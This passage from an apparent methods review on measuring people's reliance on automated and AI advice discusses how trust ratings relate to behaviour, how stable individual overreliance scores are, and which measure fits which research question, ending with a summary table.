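A hospital that wants to know what share of an aid's errors will get past its staff needs the pooled rate, as long as the experiment reflects how often each person meets those errors. A psychologist who wants to describe a typical person needs the per-person average, but it can be very noisy. When Srinivasan and Thomason averaged by person, they dropped anyone with fewer than three relevant trials. That left fewer than ten of the original 20 or 30 people in most conditions for the comparisons at low or high trust. The trends were similar to the pooled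 ones.

Dropping people also biases the sample, as it does for RAIR and RSR. A multilevel regression is a reasonable compromise because it keeps everyone in, but pulls extreme rates towards the group's average when they come from only a few trials.

### Do trust, behaviour and checking go together?

Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings, such as trust or confidence, as well as measuring behaviour. If ratings and behaviour were closely related, researchers could use questionnaires, which are cheaper, instead of measuring behaviour.

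The evidence suggests that measures of trust can't stand in for measures of behaviour. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, collected 25 published correlations between people's trust in an automated system and how much they used or followed it. The average correlation was 0.15, so trust accounted for about 2% of the variation in behaviour. The correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, but the highest came from a study of six people.

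Trust seems to have a somewhat stronger link with monitoring. In eye-tracking studies, people who trusted the automation more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31, but there were only two such studies, with 41 people in total. In another study, where people had to deliberately seek out extra information, those with more trust looked at more of it (a correlation of 0.35).

Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also examined experiments that varied how reliable the automation was. As reliability increased, trust ratings rose twice as fast as use. A study that measures only trust may therefore overstate how much behaviour will change.

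More recent work also finds weak links between trust and reliance. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 military aviators simulated flight tasks that they could hand over to automation. Neither the aviators' general willingness to trust technology nor their trust in this system predicted how much they used it. They were more likely to accept a prompt to use the automation when their workload was high. With 17 people, the study could have missed even a fairly strong link with trust. A study by He and colleagues with 249 participants likewise found no significant correlation between people's general tendency to trust automation and any of the study's reliance measures.

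Questionnaires agree better with other questionnaires. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, describes a three-question trust scale that predicted people's *intention* to rely on an AI system. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, trust ratings correlated strongly with usability ratings. Participants rated both at the end of the session, so liking the aid in general could have raised both scores.

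Srinivasan and Thomason found much higher correlations between trust and switching, partly because they used averages at each level of trust. People in their experiment also rated their trust after every problem. A rating of 7 may mean different things to two people, but a rise from 4 to 7 in one person could be informative. The pooled data can't confirm this, because the high-trust and low-trust trials may come largely from different people.

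How much people check advice correlates at most moderately with their outcomes, at 0.28 to 0.49 in the hiring study by Kupfer and colleagues. In the second alien experiment, people who followed flawed advice more often also answered faster. The paper reports correlations of −0.04 and −0.02, but these must be misprints or a different statistic, because their very small p-values imply correlations of about −0.3 or stronger.

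### How stable are individual scores?

One reason for low correlations is that a person's score may be unreliable. If *r* is the true correlation between two traits, random error in the measures reduces it to:

observed correlation = *r* × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose a trust questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a behavioural measure has a reliability of 0.45. A true correlation of 0.25 between them would then appear as 0.15. Noise could therefore explain part of Patton's low average correlation, although even 0.25 would be weak.

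A reliability of 0.45 may be realistic. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) tested 39 people twice, two weeks apart. In each session, people made 153 choices with video advice from a human adviser who was sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 if everyone gets the same score both times and close to 0 if the two scores are unrelated, was below 0.5 for how often people took the advice and 0.61 for their accuracy. Experiments on AI advice usually have far fewer trials, so their individual scores could be even less stable. However, an adviser whose intentions keep changing may make people's behaviour unusually erratic.

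Scores seem more stable within a single session. In the alien experiments, the researchers split participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half. Judging from their test statistics, about 70% of participants stayed in the same half from the first part of the session to the second, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In the first experiment, however, how people behaved in an opening five-minute block without time pressure did not predict who would overrely later. The researchers suggest that people changed their behaviour once they had experienced time pressure. But at about a minute per puzzle, each person would have seen only around two flawed recommendations in that block, too few to classify anyone reliably.

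Swaroop and colleagues report much better prediction from equally little data. They planted wrong advice in occasional "probe questions", and after two of these they could tell with 92% accuracy whether a person belonged to the more or less overreliant half. That figure is probably too high, because they classified people by their responses to all the flawed advice in the first ten minutes, which seems to include the two probes. The same responses would then count toward both the prediction and the outcome. Swaroop and colleagues doubt that overreliance is a fixed trait and expect it to vary with the task and the day. Nobody in their experiments or the earlier alien experiments came back for a second session or a different task.

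### Matching the measure to the question

The last column of this table lists the figure that a reader would most need in order to interpret each measure.

| Research question | Measure | Data needed | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often do decisions match the aid's advice? | Agreement rate | Advice and final answers | Agreement without seeing the advice |
| How often do people change to the aid's answer? | Switch rate | Initial and final answers | How often the aid was right in those disagreements |
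| How many errors does wrong advice cause? | Errors added by wrong advice | Initial answers, or an unaided group on the same cases | Gain from right advice |
| Can people tell right advice from wrong? | RAIR and RSR, or d′ | Initial answers, with enough right and wrong advice | Number of trials behind each rate |
| Do people rely too often, or in the wrong cases? | Reliance loss and discrimination loss | Initial answers, payoffs and the clues available in each case | Upper and lower estimates of the benchmark |
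| How do people respond to an alarm and to its silence? | Compliance and alarm reliance | Behaviour after alarms, during silence and without the aid | Positive and negative predictive values |
| How far does advice move a numerical estimate? | Weight of advice | Initial estimate, advice and final estimate | Best weight, and the shares who ignored or adopted the advice |
| Do people check the advice? | Verification score | A log of the evidence they opened, and a list of what was necessary | Share of aid errors they followed |
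| Do a chatbot's errors end up in people's work? | Share of planted false claims kept | The chatbot's replies and the finished text | Number of false claims each person saw |
| Are people better off with the aid? | Final accuracy | Answers from aided and unaided groups | The aid's accuracy alone |
| Do people believe the aid will help them? | Trust questionnaire | Ratings | A measure of behaviour from the same people |
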